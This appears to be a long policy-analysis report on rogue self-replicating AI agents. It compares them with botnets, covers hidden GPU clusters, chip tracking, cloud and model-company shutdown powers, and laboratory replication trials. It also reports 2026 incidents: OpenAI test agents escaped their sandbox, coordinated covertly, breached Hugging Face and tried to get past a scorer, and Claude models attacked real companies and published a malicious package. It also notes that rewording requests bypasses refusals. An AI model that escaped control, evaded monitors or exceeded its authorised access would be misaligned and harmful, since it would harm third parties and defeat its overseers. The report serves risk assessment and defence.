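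The argument that clusters could be hidden depends on how little hardware one copy of a model needs. GLM-5.2 fits on a single server with eight H100s, and even a model with 10 trillion parameters would need only eight or nine such servers at 4 bits per parameter. One server draws roughly 10 kilowatts at full load, about as much as a home charger for an electric car. A building with 10,000 H100s would stand out in any electricity company's records, but a hundred small clusters in different places would look like ordinary businesses.

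Suppose the population consists of 100 clusters of 100 H100 GPUs each, and defenders have a 2 per cent chance of discovering any given cluster in a month. The chance that they find at least one in the first month is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 per cent, compared with 2 per cent if there were only one cluster. Suppose the first discovery alarms them enough that they then find 20 per cent of the remaining clusters every month. After a year, about 7 of the 100 clusters are left (100 × 0.8^12), with 700 H100s. The chance that defenders have found every cluster is below one in a thousand after one year and about 62 per cent after two. If every four surviving clusters managed to set up one new cluster a month, gains would cancel losses.

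These percentages are invented, but the dispute is over the calculation's assumption that finding one cluster doesn't help in finding the next. If the clusters share a supplier or a bank account, one police raid could expose dozens of them. METR's conclusion therefore depends on agents being able to keep their clusters separate, each with its own suppliers and security. Few botnet operators have been that careful, and Kimwolf's alleged operator was not one of them.

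The three authors disagreed on whether weak agents, only just able to copy themselves, would ever reach 10,000 H100-equivalents. They might, because they would arrive early, when nobody had prepared for them, and even a small profit per GPU could be reinvested in more GPUs. But they would have to compete with human criminals who use the same models and make fewer mistakes. Banks and cloud companies would also learn from the first cases, and slow growth would give them more time to do so.

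METR gave rogue replication a lower priority than some other threats, and critics of Segerie and Gedeon's essay have argued for such a ranking. They say escaped agents would have a tiny fraction of an AI company's hardware and would spend much of their effort avoiding capture. Meanwhile, companies would be giving millions of copies of equally capable models access to sensitive work, where a model with bad goals could do harm without escaping. The critics add that researchers first used replication as a convenient benchmark for how independent a model had become, and only later began to treat it as a danger in its own right.

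This argument is about how much rogue agents matter, not how hard they would be to stop. It also depends on AI companies continuing to move ahead. If governments slowed the companies down, the agents would no longer fall behind. The critics reply that a world able to agree on a slowdown could also agree to cut off rogue agents. That is plausible for most of the agents but less so for the last few clusters.

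### What has changed since 2024

In 2024 the argument depended on someone stealing or leaking a model, or on a model escaping, because the models anyone could download were too weak. A capable enough model is now much easier to get, because GLM-5.2 is free to download and has completed Anthropic's replication trials.

There is also better evidence that large numbers of advanced chips can change hands illegally. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports a claim from the office of Senator Mike Rounds that at least eight Chinese networks had each made deals above $100 million. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, $100 million buys about 3,300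 chips, so three such networks could supply METR's 10,000. Rounds was promoting a bill against smuggling, and the smugglers were people with wealthy customers, so this is weak evidence of what agents could do, though it does show that the authorities have not kept track of the hardware.

Congress may soon change that with the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check where exported AI chips are. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers, called the requirement "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it. Nvidia has not confirmed this. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that in early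 December the last senator whose approval the bill needed agreed to add it to the annual defence bill, but Congress still had to pass the package.

The Chip Security Act would do less against rogue agents than its name suggests. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which covers chips exported to or moved within foreign countries and gives the government up to a year to impose the location requirement. Periodic inspections could satisfy that requirement, and Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the chips first. A location check also shows only where a chip is, so a GPU that agents had rented or hijacked in its approved data centre would still pass.

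Cloud companies could see more than they do, but American providers have no binding duty to verify their customers or to tell the government who they are, as the think tank CNAS (2026) pointed out in June. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, gives an example. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud, and this came to light only when Reuters journalists read Chinese procurement documents. The Biden and Trump administrations have both proposed rules that would require providers to check their customers. METR argued that the companies best placed to find the agents have little obligation to try, and that argument has held up well.

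### Why shutdown might succeed

A cloud company that identifies a rogue agent has far more power over it than anyone has over a hijacked camera. It can close the account under its own terms of service, without a court order or permission to enter a machine. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that companies that rent out computing power should be legally required to keep records, verify what customers do and act against those who break the rules. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet dominate the market, according to *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025), so an agreement among the three would cover much of the world's rented hardware, although many smaller firms also rent out GPUs.

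Whether a company would use this power depends on what the agent does. An agent that stops paying would get attention quickly, but one that pays its own bill on time, as in Aguirre's scenario, and breaks no obvious law brings the company money. It is not clearly illegal for an AI agent to rent a server. Some legal scholars think a company could exist without any human owner, in which case the agent's account would have a lawful holder.

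Many people could act in that case, though nobody would have to. A cloud company can drop a customer over bad publicity. Card networks can press the cloud company, much as Visa used fines to press the banks in the spam trade. If the agent commits fraud or breaks into computers, police can seize the server. An agent that stayed within the law would be the hardest to remove, but people would also have the least reason to remove it.

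The strength of the response depends partly on how much harm the agents do. People might neglect agents that ran small scams, as they neglected Conficker, but agents that shut down a hospital would face police, intelligence services and large technology companies. Defenders are therefore more likely to contain a dangerous population than to eliminate a quiet one. This argument is weaker for a population that stayed quiet while it grew, because the strong response would come only after it had spread.

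Geography may help defenders more against rogue AI than against botnets. Bogachev has been safe in Russia for years, and a botnet's leader needs only a laptop there. A large AI population needs advanced chips, and countries under sanctions have few of them and many official uses for them. Most other countries with many GPUs trade heavily with the countries that cybercrime targets and would come under pressure to act. But that pressure works slowly, and a few dozen GPUs may not be worth a diplomatic dispute.

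### Released weights and unmonitored clusters

Barnett (2026) asks in *The Closing Window* whether governments could still restrain AI development if they decided they had to. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation concerned with extreme risks from AI, and is pessimistic about any plan that waits until a dangerous model exists. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, which are hard to hide, but the finished model can run on only a few.

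Barnett thinks that if the weights of a dangerous model became public, it could be "effectively impossible" to prevent people from running the model on unmonitored clusters. He considers it very likely that such a model would be small enough to run on them. If only a limited group had the weights, the authorities would have some chance to step in, but they could not verify that nobody had made another copy. Even a developer that deleted its own model could not prove it, because ordinary training leaves many copies on many chips.

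Mirai's code is a close parallel, since it was still around after its authors were convicted. But model weights, like Mirai's code, are harmless while they sit on a disk. Defenders have to find the hardware that runs them, and Barnett is less gloomy about the hardware. He says that the vast majority of AI chips, measured by performance, are in relatively few large data centres. However, the number outside them is growing, and he thinks wide proliferation might be irreversible.

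Barnett writes that shutting down a catastrophically dangerous self-replicating agent could prove "extraordinarily difficult". He mentions a RAND report on extreme countermeasures, such as setting off electromagnetic pulses at high altitude or disabling the global internet, and doubts that even these would be enough, since some data centres have shielding. He relies on METR's 2024 account for the abilities such agents would need, so he repeats METR's argument more than he confirms it. He also grants that some agents might spread widely without being able to do large-scale harm.

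His remedies are more useful for the comparison than his warnings. He proposes that governments track existing chips, require tamper-resistant location checks on new ones, and limit small buyers' direct purchases, so that they rent computing power remotely instead. That would put more of the world's GPUs in buildings where a company can switch them off. Agents could still rent those GPUs or break into them, so the plan would work against them only if the companies also checked who their customers were.

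### Agents that borrow a company's model

Provider-dependent agents spread much more easily because they don't have to copy the model's weights. Agents that run on OpenClaw, a free program that became popular in early 2026, differ from one another only in a handful of text files, which total about 50 kilobytes, half the size of Mirai. To replicate, an agent copies these files to another server, installs OpenClaw there and starts it. Current models can do each of these steps.

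But each copy depends on a company's model, and only a few companies run the most capable closed models. Together, those companies could stop every copy that uses these models, no matter how many servers hold the copies' files.

Anthropic's response to a US government order in June 2026 showed how fast a model company can act. The order required it to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June, according to a company statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). Anthropic announced the same day that it had disabled both models for everyone. The order's legal basis was export controls, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes it as an escalation in their use.

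CADE points out in *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* that the order did not demand a complete shutdown. Anthropic cut off all its customers to be sure of complying. This is good evidence that a company can switch off a model within hours, but weaker evidence that it can cut off the right users. A rogue agent's queries may look like those of any other customer. Cutting off everyone would stop the agent but also cut off hospitals, banks and software companies that rely on the same model, and no company would do that lightly over a few scams.

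A company can take days to find the right users even when the agents are its own. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

Open-weight models weaken providers' control. A developer can refuse any query to a closed model, wherever it comes from, but can't control how others use an open-weight model once they have downloaded it. Any company with GPUs can offer the model to customers, so an agent that loses access at one company can send the same queries to another. Defenders then have to persuade dozens of companies in many countries, rather than a handful, to cut the agent off, and the agent can keep running if even one of them serves it. If all of them refused, an agent with enough money or skill could still run the model on its own hardware.

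Until recently this mattered little, because open-weight models were poor at long tasks. An agent that switched to one kept running but became less competent. The gap between open-weight and closed models has narrowed enough for GLM-5.2 to replicate in trials, so the advantage defenders get from closed models is likely to shrink further.

Some people want to remove the need for hosting and model companies by running agents on networks of independently owned computers and paying in cryptocurrency. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the possible dangers of combining the two technologies, but find that such decentralised infrastructure has seen no real adoption in mainstream AI. For now, each copy of an agent needs a hosting company and a model company, and either can stop that copy.

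### Who could act, and how fast

Both botnets and AI agents depend on things that other people control. The table compares these chokepoints. The speeds for botnets come from actual cases, while most of those for AI agents are estimates that assume someone has already identified the target.

| Chokepoint | Who controls it | Legal power | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet's command server | Hosting and network companies | Terms of service, court order or seizure warrant | Lumen blocked four to five a day; Kimwolf's operators replaced them within hours |
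| Botnet's web addresses | Domain registries | Court order or voluntary cooperation | Under three weeks for Conficker's 50,000 a day |
| Hijacked household device | Owner and internet provider | Provider's contract with the customer | About a day for a typical quarantined Mirai infection |
| Rented GPU | Cloud company | Terms of service or warrant | Minutes |
| GPU that agents bought through helpers | Whoever has the building | Search warrant in that country | Days to months |
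| Closed model | Its developer | Terms of service or government order | Hours, as in June 2026 |
| Open-weight model | Everyone with a copy | None that reaches every copy | No general shut-off |

AI agents can be cut off faster than a botnet where a company controls their hardware or model. Police action against a botnet often needs several governments. The March 2026 operation against Kimwolf and three other botnets involved the United States, Germany and Canada, according to *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A cloud company can close an account on its own. Cutting off agents that rent GPUs or depend on a closed model would therefore be easier than botnet history suggests.

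Rogue agents could be harder to find than a botnet, though. Researchers could count Conficker's infections from outside because the infected computers kept contacting sinkholes. An agent on a rented GPU would not have to send any such signal. Often only the cloud company could tell that something was wrong, and if it did not look, outsiders would have no good way to estimate how many agents there were or tell whether a shutdown had worked.

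## Laboratory tests of AI agents that copy themselves and adapt

A population of AI agents without an operator would have to copy itself and then make the kind of repairs that Kimwolf's operators made. Researchers have hardly tested whether agents can make such repairs, but they have tested copying in laboratories for several years, and the results have improved quickly.

People use "adapt" for three abilities. An agent can adjust to an unfamiliar machine, for example by working out how to run a model on a type of processor that is new to it. A population can learn across generations, so that later copies succeed more often. A population can also respond to defenders who try to remove it and change their methods when it changes its own. Kimwolf's operators could do all three, while Conficker could do none of them after its authors left.

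### Testing the parts

In 2025 the most detailed evidence came from *RepliBench*, a set of tests built by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute's researchers worked out that, to replicate outside a laboratory, an agent would have to obtain a model's weights, install them on new computers, acquire money or computing power, and keep its access for a long time. They divided these four needs into 20 types of task. In their paper, Black, Stickland and colleagues report 86 individual tasks and five models, but the institute's own summary gives seven models and, in one place, 65 tasks.

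The best model scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 types of task, and on the hardest versions of 9 of them. The scoring was generous, because a model got credit for a task if at least one of ten attempts succeeded. A model that succeeds at a task only 7 per cent of the time would have about a 50 per cent chance of getting credit for it.

Models did well at renting servers and handling cryptocurrency, and they sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. They struggled to set up copies that kept running and to get model weights past realistic security. Every model failed the identity check, which required a convincing photograph of an invented person and a matching document. AISI expected this to change soon because image generators had improved since the test. Customer checks at cloud companies would be one of the better defences against agents that rent hardware, but they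 may therefore need more than photographs.

RepliBench tested the parts of replication separately, not the whole process from start to finish. AISI argued that a model that could not do all the parts probably could not replicate, but it did not claim that a model that could do them all would be able to. Small failure rates add up over a long sequence. An agent that completes each of six steps 90 per cent of the time gets through all six only 53 per cent of the time (0.9^6). Three studies published in 2026 tested more of the steps together.

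### From break-in to working copy

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI abilities, published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* in May 2026. Its researchers told an agent to break into a particular server and install a working model there, together with the software that turns the model into an agent, then gave it no further help. The researchers counted a run as successful if the model on the new server answered questions.

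Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, succeeded in 29 of the 36 runs in which it did not refuse the task (81 per cent). Because its weights were on Anthropic's servers, it installed Qwen3.5-122B, a large open-weight model, rather than a copy of itself. Outside the laboratory, Anthropic could then cut off the Claude agent but not the self-hosted Qwen agent it had left behind.

Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, copied itself in 16 of 48 runs (33 per cent) on a single data-centre GPU that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be between about 22 and 47 per cent.

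Leaving a working copy was harder than breaking in. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, gained full control of the server in all 36 of its runs but left a working copy in only two. Over the following nine months, agents therefore improved mainly at moving and installing the model, the steps that distinguish an AI agent from an ordinary worm. Palisade's researchers attributed many of the remaining failures to slow transfers or to agents running out of room for the text they were working on.

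They also tested whether a copy could make further copies. In one trial, Qwen3.6-27B started on a server in Canada and spread in turn to servers in the United States, Finland and India, each with a different flaw. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and then the researchers stopped it. The trial showed that such a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed. In repeated trials with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, excluding refusals, the success rate was 19 per cent at the first step, 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third. If every copy had only one attempt, about one chain in a thousand would complete all three steps.

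But a real agent could keep trying. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. An agent that succeeded a third of the time and spent 45 minutes on each attempt would make a new copy in a little over two hours on average, provided that it always had another suitable server to attack. Palisade's researchers think finding such servers would probably be the main obstacle, since each needs a powerful enough GPU and a flaw the agent can exploit. They did not test this, because they told the agent which server to attack. Each target also had a single, easy flaw and none of the protections that companies normally use. After breaking in, the agent could find login details in places where real web applications rarely store them.

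Refusals were another obstacle. Qwen3.5-122B refused the task in 77 of 124 runs at the first step and in 327 of 421 at the third. A population of agents that often refused to continue would have a handicap that no botnet has. But the refusals were inconsistent, and rewording the request often avoided them. Anyone who has an open-weight model can also train it to stop refusing. Chris Canal, head of EquiStamp, which tests AI models, told Engadget that "basically any strategy you Google for removing safeguards from a model works".

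Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, tested their worm in June on a more varied target, an isolated network they built from 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and smart devices. They planted common weaknesses in the machines. The worm ran without human help for seven days, and the researchers repeated the experiment 15 times. On average, it gained high-level access to 23.1 of the 33 machines and copied itself to 20.4. In some runs it reached a seventh generation of copies.

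Growing from one agent to about 21 in a week means doubling every 1.6 days. In the example based on the Mirai quarantine study, an infection that doubled in less than about 3.8 days could outgrow even universal quarantine. But the researchers had filled the test network with weaknesses. On the open internet, a worm would spend most of its time on machines it could not enter, so it would spread much more slowly.

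The worm ran its model on hijacked machines with a GPU. Copies on weaker machines had no model and sent their queries to the GPU machines. These work much like a botnet's command servers, except that the worm can set up new ones without anyone renting them, so removing one would not stop the spread.

Zhou and Freeman, whose October report for Anthropic included the test with television boxes, also tested replication on eight emulated Android devices. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. The researchers had made the break-in trivial by leaving a maintenance port open without a password. According to Saxton, they call the results an upper bound and admit, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

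GLM-5.2 stayed on its own server and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, on each device, so it was not copying itself either. Tom's Hardware reports that none of the other open-weight models in the test could complete the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed them. The researchers had given these models a way to ask a larger model for help, but the models did not use it effectively.

| Trial | Task | Result | What made it easier |
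|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade, Claude Opus 4.6 | Break into a server and install a Qwen model | 81% of runs without a refusal | Named target, one planted flaw, no defences |
| Palisade, Qwen3.6-27B | Break into a server and install itself | 33% of runs without a refusal | Same |
| Guan and colleagues | Spread through 33 machines in seven days | 20.4 machines on average | Planted weaknesses, specialised software around the model |
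| Zhou and Freeman, GLM-5.2 | Install a small model on eight emulated devices | All eight in four of five trials | No password, GLM-5.2 on a separate server |
| Zhou and Freeman, Qwen3.5-9B | Start inference on nine types of hardware | Eight of nine | No break-in required |

Researchers had set up all these agents to replicate, so the trials measure ability rather than inclination. Evidence on inclination is mixed. Palisade's researchers cite another group's finding that more than half of the models it tested tried to copy themselves under certain working pressures. They also report that the UK institute had seen no spontaneous attempts, even as success on its replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. Inclination matters less if somebody deliberately releases a population of agents with instructions to keep spreading.

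### Unfamiliar machines

The trials best support the claim that agents can adjust to machines they have not seen before. Qwen3.5-9B, a model small enough for a gaming computer, started inference on eight of nine types of hardware. According to Tom's Hardware, these included a small Nvidia board, Apple computers, ordinary servers and one of Google's AI chips. Marek would have needed a separate version of his program for many of them.

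The Palisade agents also varied their approach from run to run, using several methods to move the weights and arranging the software differently on each server. In some runs, the agent noticed that the Qwen model was publicly available and downloaded it from Hugging Face without anyone suggesting it. This variety makes detection harder, because a rule written to match one copy may not match the next.

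Guan's worm exploited three weaknesses that became public only after its model's training ended. It read the published security advisories during the run and worked out attacks from them. An owner could mostly keep Conficker out with one patch and strong passwords, but a worm that reads new advisories could keep finding ways into machines whose owners are slow to update. It would not need to discover any flaws itself, and the result does not show that it could.

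Some of this adaptability came from software that Guan and colleagues built around the model. Small models often lack specialised security knowledge and lose track of what they have already tried, so the software supplied guidance, recorded the model's discoveries and handled common tasks. They argue that such models already reason well enough and mostly lack information. If so, a group of skilled programmers can build this software once and every later copy can use it. But the worm might do much worse in situations that its programmers had not foreseen. The Palisade agents depended less on such help, since they used general-purpose software that nobody had adjusted for replication.

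### Bailey's objections

Michael Bailey, the Georgia Tech professor who studied Mirai, thinks Anthropic's results are less novel than they appear, because Mirai already ran on varied hardware and AI would mainly automate the work people did for each new type of hardware. "It's not going to do new stuff," he told Engadget. "It's going to change the economics between attackers and defenders."

This is probably right for a botnet with an operator. Marek would save the days he now spends rewriting his program for a new model of doorbell, and he could attack more kinds of device for the same money. Doorbell owners would be worse off, but police could still arrest him.

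Automating the work matters much more for a population without an operator. Mozi can't infect a type of device that its creators did not prepare it for, so it will eventually run out of hosts as owners replace their old devices. Agents that can prepare themselves to infect new types of device don't have this limit. Bailey's description of the results can therefore be accurate, and botnet history can still understate how long such a population could last.

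Bailey also objected that the devices in Anthropic's replication trial were emulated and the break-in trivial. The Palisade and Guan trials partly address this objection because their agents had to find and exploit a flaw in each machine, but those flaws were planted and both models needed a proper GPU. Nobody has yet shown a small model breaking into real household devices, installing itself and repeating the process from there. Separate studies have shown success at each part, which is encouraging for an attacker, but AISI's warning about parts and wholes applies to these studies too.

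The tests partly support his doubts about the word "self-replicating". Guan's worm installs a program on weaker machines that is controlled by a model running elsewhere, much as he predicted. But the worm also copies the model when it reaches a suitable GPU. Qwen3.6-27B's spread from Canada to India is closer still to ordinary self-replication, because each server received the whole model and could continue without the previous one.

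Canal took the forecast more seriously than Bailey did. He told Engadget that he would have started worrying about self-replicating models in the summer of 2027, a little later than Anthropic suggests. He also thought that Anthropic's staff might well predict better than he could, because they see research that outsiders do not.

### Learning across generations

Anthropic's researchers also simulated a kind of evolution in which each copy left its successors notes on what had worked and failed. Centrum.cz reports that Qwen3.5-9B's success rate at setting up inference rose from 45 per cent to between 61 and 84 per cent. *Anthropic предупреждает* gives only the 84 per cent figure.

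An improvement of this size could determine whether a slow population grows. Suppose each attempt by Qwen on a television box takes 51 hours, the slow end of its estimated range, whether or not it succeeds. Without the notes, at a success rate of 45 per cent, one new installation takes 113 hours on average (51 ÷ 0.45). With them, it takes 84 hours at a 61 per cent success rate and 61 hours at 84 per cent. Under universal quarantine, an infection had to double within about 92 hours to keep growing, so this population would shrink without the notes and grow with them. The calculation leaves out the time to find devices and transfer the model, and nobody has tested whether the notes would help as much on real television boxes.

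The results also suggest that an AI botnet could vary its behaviour without retraining its models, which Anthropic did not try. Bailey thinks it would have to retrain them before it could vary its behaviour and its signature (the features by which security software recognises malware). But Qwen improved with notes while its weights stayed the same, and the Palisade agents chose different methods without any retraining. Guan's worm used information that was not in its model's training data. Retraining might still be necessary for larger gains, since notes can give a model things to try but can't make it much better at reasoning. Bailey has a stronger case on signatures, because if the copies all carry the same weights, defenders have a very large and distinctive file to look for, although many legitimate users also have that file on their computers.

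Notes are less useful when the next machine differs from the last one, and a mistaken lesson can spread as easily as a correct one. Defenders who captured a copy could read its notes to learn how the agents were getting in. They might also be able to plant false notes, much as police fed false entries into the contact lists of GameOver Zeus.

The Palisade copies did not learn in this way. Each server in the chain received the original instruction but no information about what had happened on earlier servers. Qwen3.5-122B's success rate fell from 19 to 9 to 6 per cent, but this does not prove that copies get worse, because the targets at each step had different flaws.

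### Defenders who fight back

Kimwolf's operators faced opponents who watched them and then attacked their replacement systems. In an equivalent test for AI agents, defenders would close the agents' way in, delete copies and block the machines that run the model while the agents tried to recover. None of the main 2026 results comes from such a test.

The Palisade targets had no web application firewall or intrusion detection system, and Anthropic's devices were also open to attack. *Anthropic предупреждает* reports that the researchers expect AI botnets to adapt to defensive measures by themselves, but the researchers did not observe this. Guan and colleagues gave their worm no means of hiding because they did not want to create a more dangerous weapon than the experiment required. They left defences against such worms for further research.

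Some older tests come a little closer. RepliBench protected a model's weights with security measures of different strengths, and models had trouble with the more realistic ones. But those measures stayed the same during a test, so an agent could try one approach after another without anybody noticing and preparing for the next attempt.

Other researchers have tested how agents behave when they are about to be shut down. BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* describes an early study at Fudan University in China, in which one open-weight model made a working copy of itself in five of ten trials and another did so in nine of ten. In one scenario, the researchers programmed the agent to detect an approaching shutdown and copy itself first. BGR stresses that the models were following orders. The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework report (v1.5) also includes a termination scenario. These tests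 can show whether an agent will copy itself to avoid a shutdown, but they don't test whether the copy can evade people who go looking for it.

There is some reason to expect that agents could work around a defender's countermeasures. The Fudan agents solved ordinary problems by replacing missing files, stopping programs that got in the way or restarting the system. An agent may treat a newly blocked port as just another technical fault, and the same skills could help it find a way around. If an owner patched the weakness that Guan's worm had used, the worm would also have others to try.

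Unlike a missing file, human defenders can watch an agent without revealing themselves, let it lead them to other copies, and then act against all of them at once. They can also feed it false information. The agent would have to realise that someone was deceiving it, and perhaps give up a method that still seemed to work. Success at installing software is little evidence that it could do this. Kimwolf's operators had to anticipate their opponents when they moved their server directory to a blockchain, because they were preparing for the next takedown as well as recovering from the last one.

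Agents may not need to outwit defenders if they can spread widely before anyone responds. Palisade's researchers compared the agents' replication time of 30 to 60 minutes with the median of 10 days that companies take to detect an intrusion. This comparison favours the agents, because the 10-day figure comes from a 2024 report on intrusions in general, and many intruders take care to avoid detection. An agent that moves 119 GB of weights and then keeps a GPU busy is easier to notice, except in a company that normally runs AI models, where both would look routine.

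Speed also helps the agents most at the start. Once defenders know about a population and begin removing it, the agents have to find new ways into machines faster than defenders close the old ones. How fast they can do this depends partly on their hardware. Guan's worm planned its attacks with a model on a GPU, which is far faster than a group of television boxes.

Guan and colleagues plan to publish their test network so that other researchers can test defences on it. A useful trial would let the worm spread for a few days, have a team close its main way in, and measure how long the worm took to start growing again. Researchers could then compare that time with Kimwolf's recovery times.

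## Incident reports from 2026 of AI agents acting without authorization

An accident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 was closer to such a trial than the laboratory tests were. Engineers closed the routes AI agents had been using to get out of a test environment, but other agents found new ones within days. Those agents then broke into Hugging Face, whose staff could not tell where the attack came from.

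### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. To pass, an agent has to retrieve secret data, called the "flag", from its target. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards that block hacking in its public products, because it wanted to measure the limits of its models' abilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but all of them could install software from the same internal server, which ran a program called Artifactory.

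Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI later reported that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model in its own tests, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and the server was one of the few things they could access.

The agents had started to misuse the server two months earlier, during training. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and replied, and the server became a message board. In late June, agents taking ExploitGym gave themselves administrator rights on the server. Their activity knocked it out on 4 July. The next day OpenAI took it offline and cancelled the agents' passwords, and by 6 July it had blocked the flaws they had used. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. On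 8 July agents set up a new message board by a different method and reached the public internet through a previously unknown flaw.

That is about as fast as Kimwolf's operators replaced their servers, but the agents had an easier task. OpenAI restarted the tests itself and did not expect the agents to regroup, because its incident response managers had not realised that the agents were communicating. OpenAI had also trained the main model during the weeks when the first message board was open, so the model may have learned to look for one.

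OpenAI later let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, study the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the new board between 8 and 13 July, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. The agents on the board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack.

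Nobody had told the agents how to organise themselves. One agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of the total on the board while it was active. The agents it chose often passed parts of the work on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator. Agents used words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with each other, but they still came into conflict. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, because the results would help the other agents.

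On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login details that people had left exposed online, and posted them to the board. Early the next morning the same agent found that a specially made dataset could make Hugging Face's servers reveal private information. Hundreds of agents stopped their other work to join in. According to OpenAI, they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. In all, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

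The agents did not need the attack even to cheat, because within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They did not submit these flags because they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI says they were trying to find or steal solutions. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents were trying to get around.

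### Who noticed, and who could stop it

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a monitoring system that uses language models to sort real alarms from false ones. The company cut the agents off on 13 July, two days after the attack began, then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced passwords. Its staff used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Commercial models refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers, so the staff ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own hardware. Open-weight models can evidently help defenders as well as rogue agents.

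Hugging Face could protect only its own machines. It reported the break-in to the police and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing which model or company was behind it. OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time, but did not know they were the attackers. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July, an alarm alerted OpenAI to agents' activity on its own systems. At first, nothing linked this activity to the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in.

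| Date in 2026 | Days from start of attack | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | −46 | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the first message board and getting onto the internet |
| 27 June | −14 | After an alarm, OpenAI's staff on duty decided that the test could continue |
| 5 July | −6 | After a second alarm, OpenAI took the server offline |
| 13 July | 2 | Hugging Face cut the agents off |
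| 20 July | 9 | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack and stopped the tests |
| 25 July | 14 | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model |
| 29 July | 18 | OpenAI shut down one more version of the model, which it had overlooked |

OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what was happening. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. It had not acted sooner because it did not know, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that the company had missed several chances to find out. After it knew, it still needed nine days to find the last running version of the model on its own computers. Removing every copy was the slowest part, as it is with botnets, although one company owned all the hardware and nobody was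 hiding the machines from it.

### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its records of 141,006 test runs for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The instructions for each test described a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests.

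In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of customer or business records. In another, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the company as real.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public site from which programmers install code. It needed an email address to open an account there, and first tried to get a phone number so that it could register one. It couldn't find money to pay for a number, which slowed it down until it found a free email service that didn't require one. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it before PyPI's automatic security checks removed it.

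The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic's first search also missed a fourth incident, which, according to its later assessment, staff found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. The incident dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had relied on an AI agent to pick out the relevant runs and had overlooked some that had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine 9.2 million of them more closely, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

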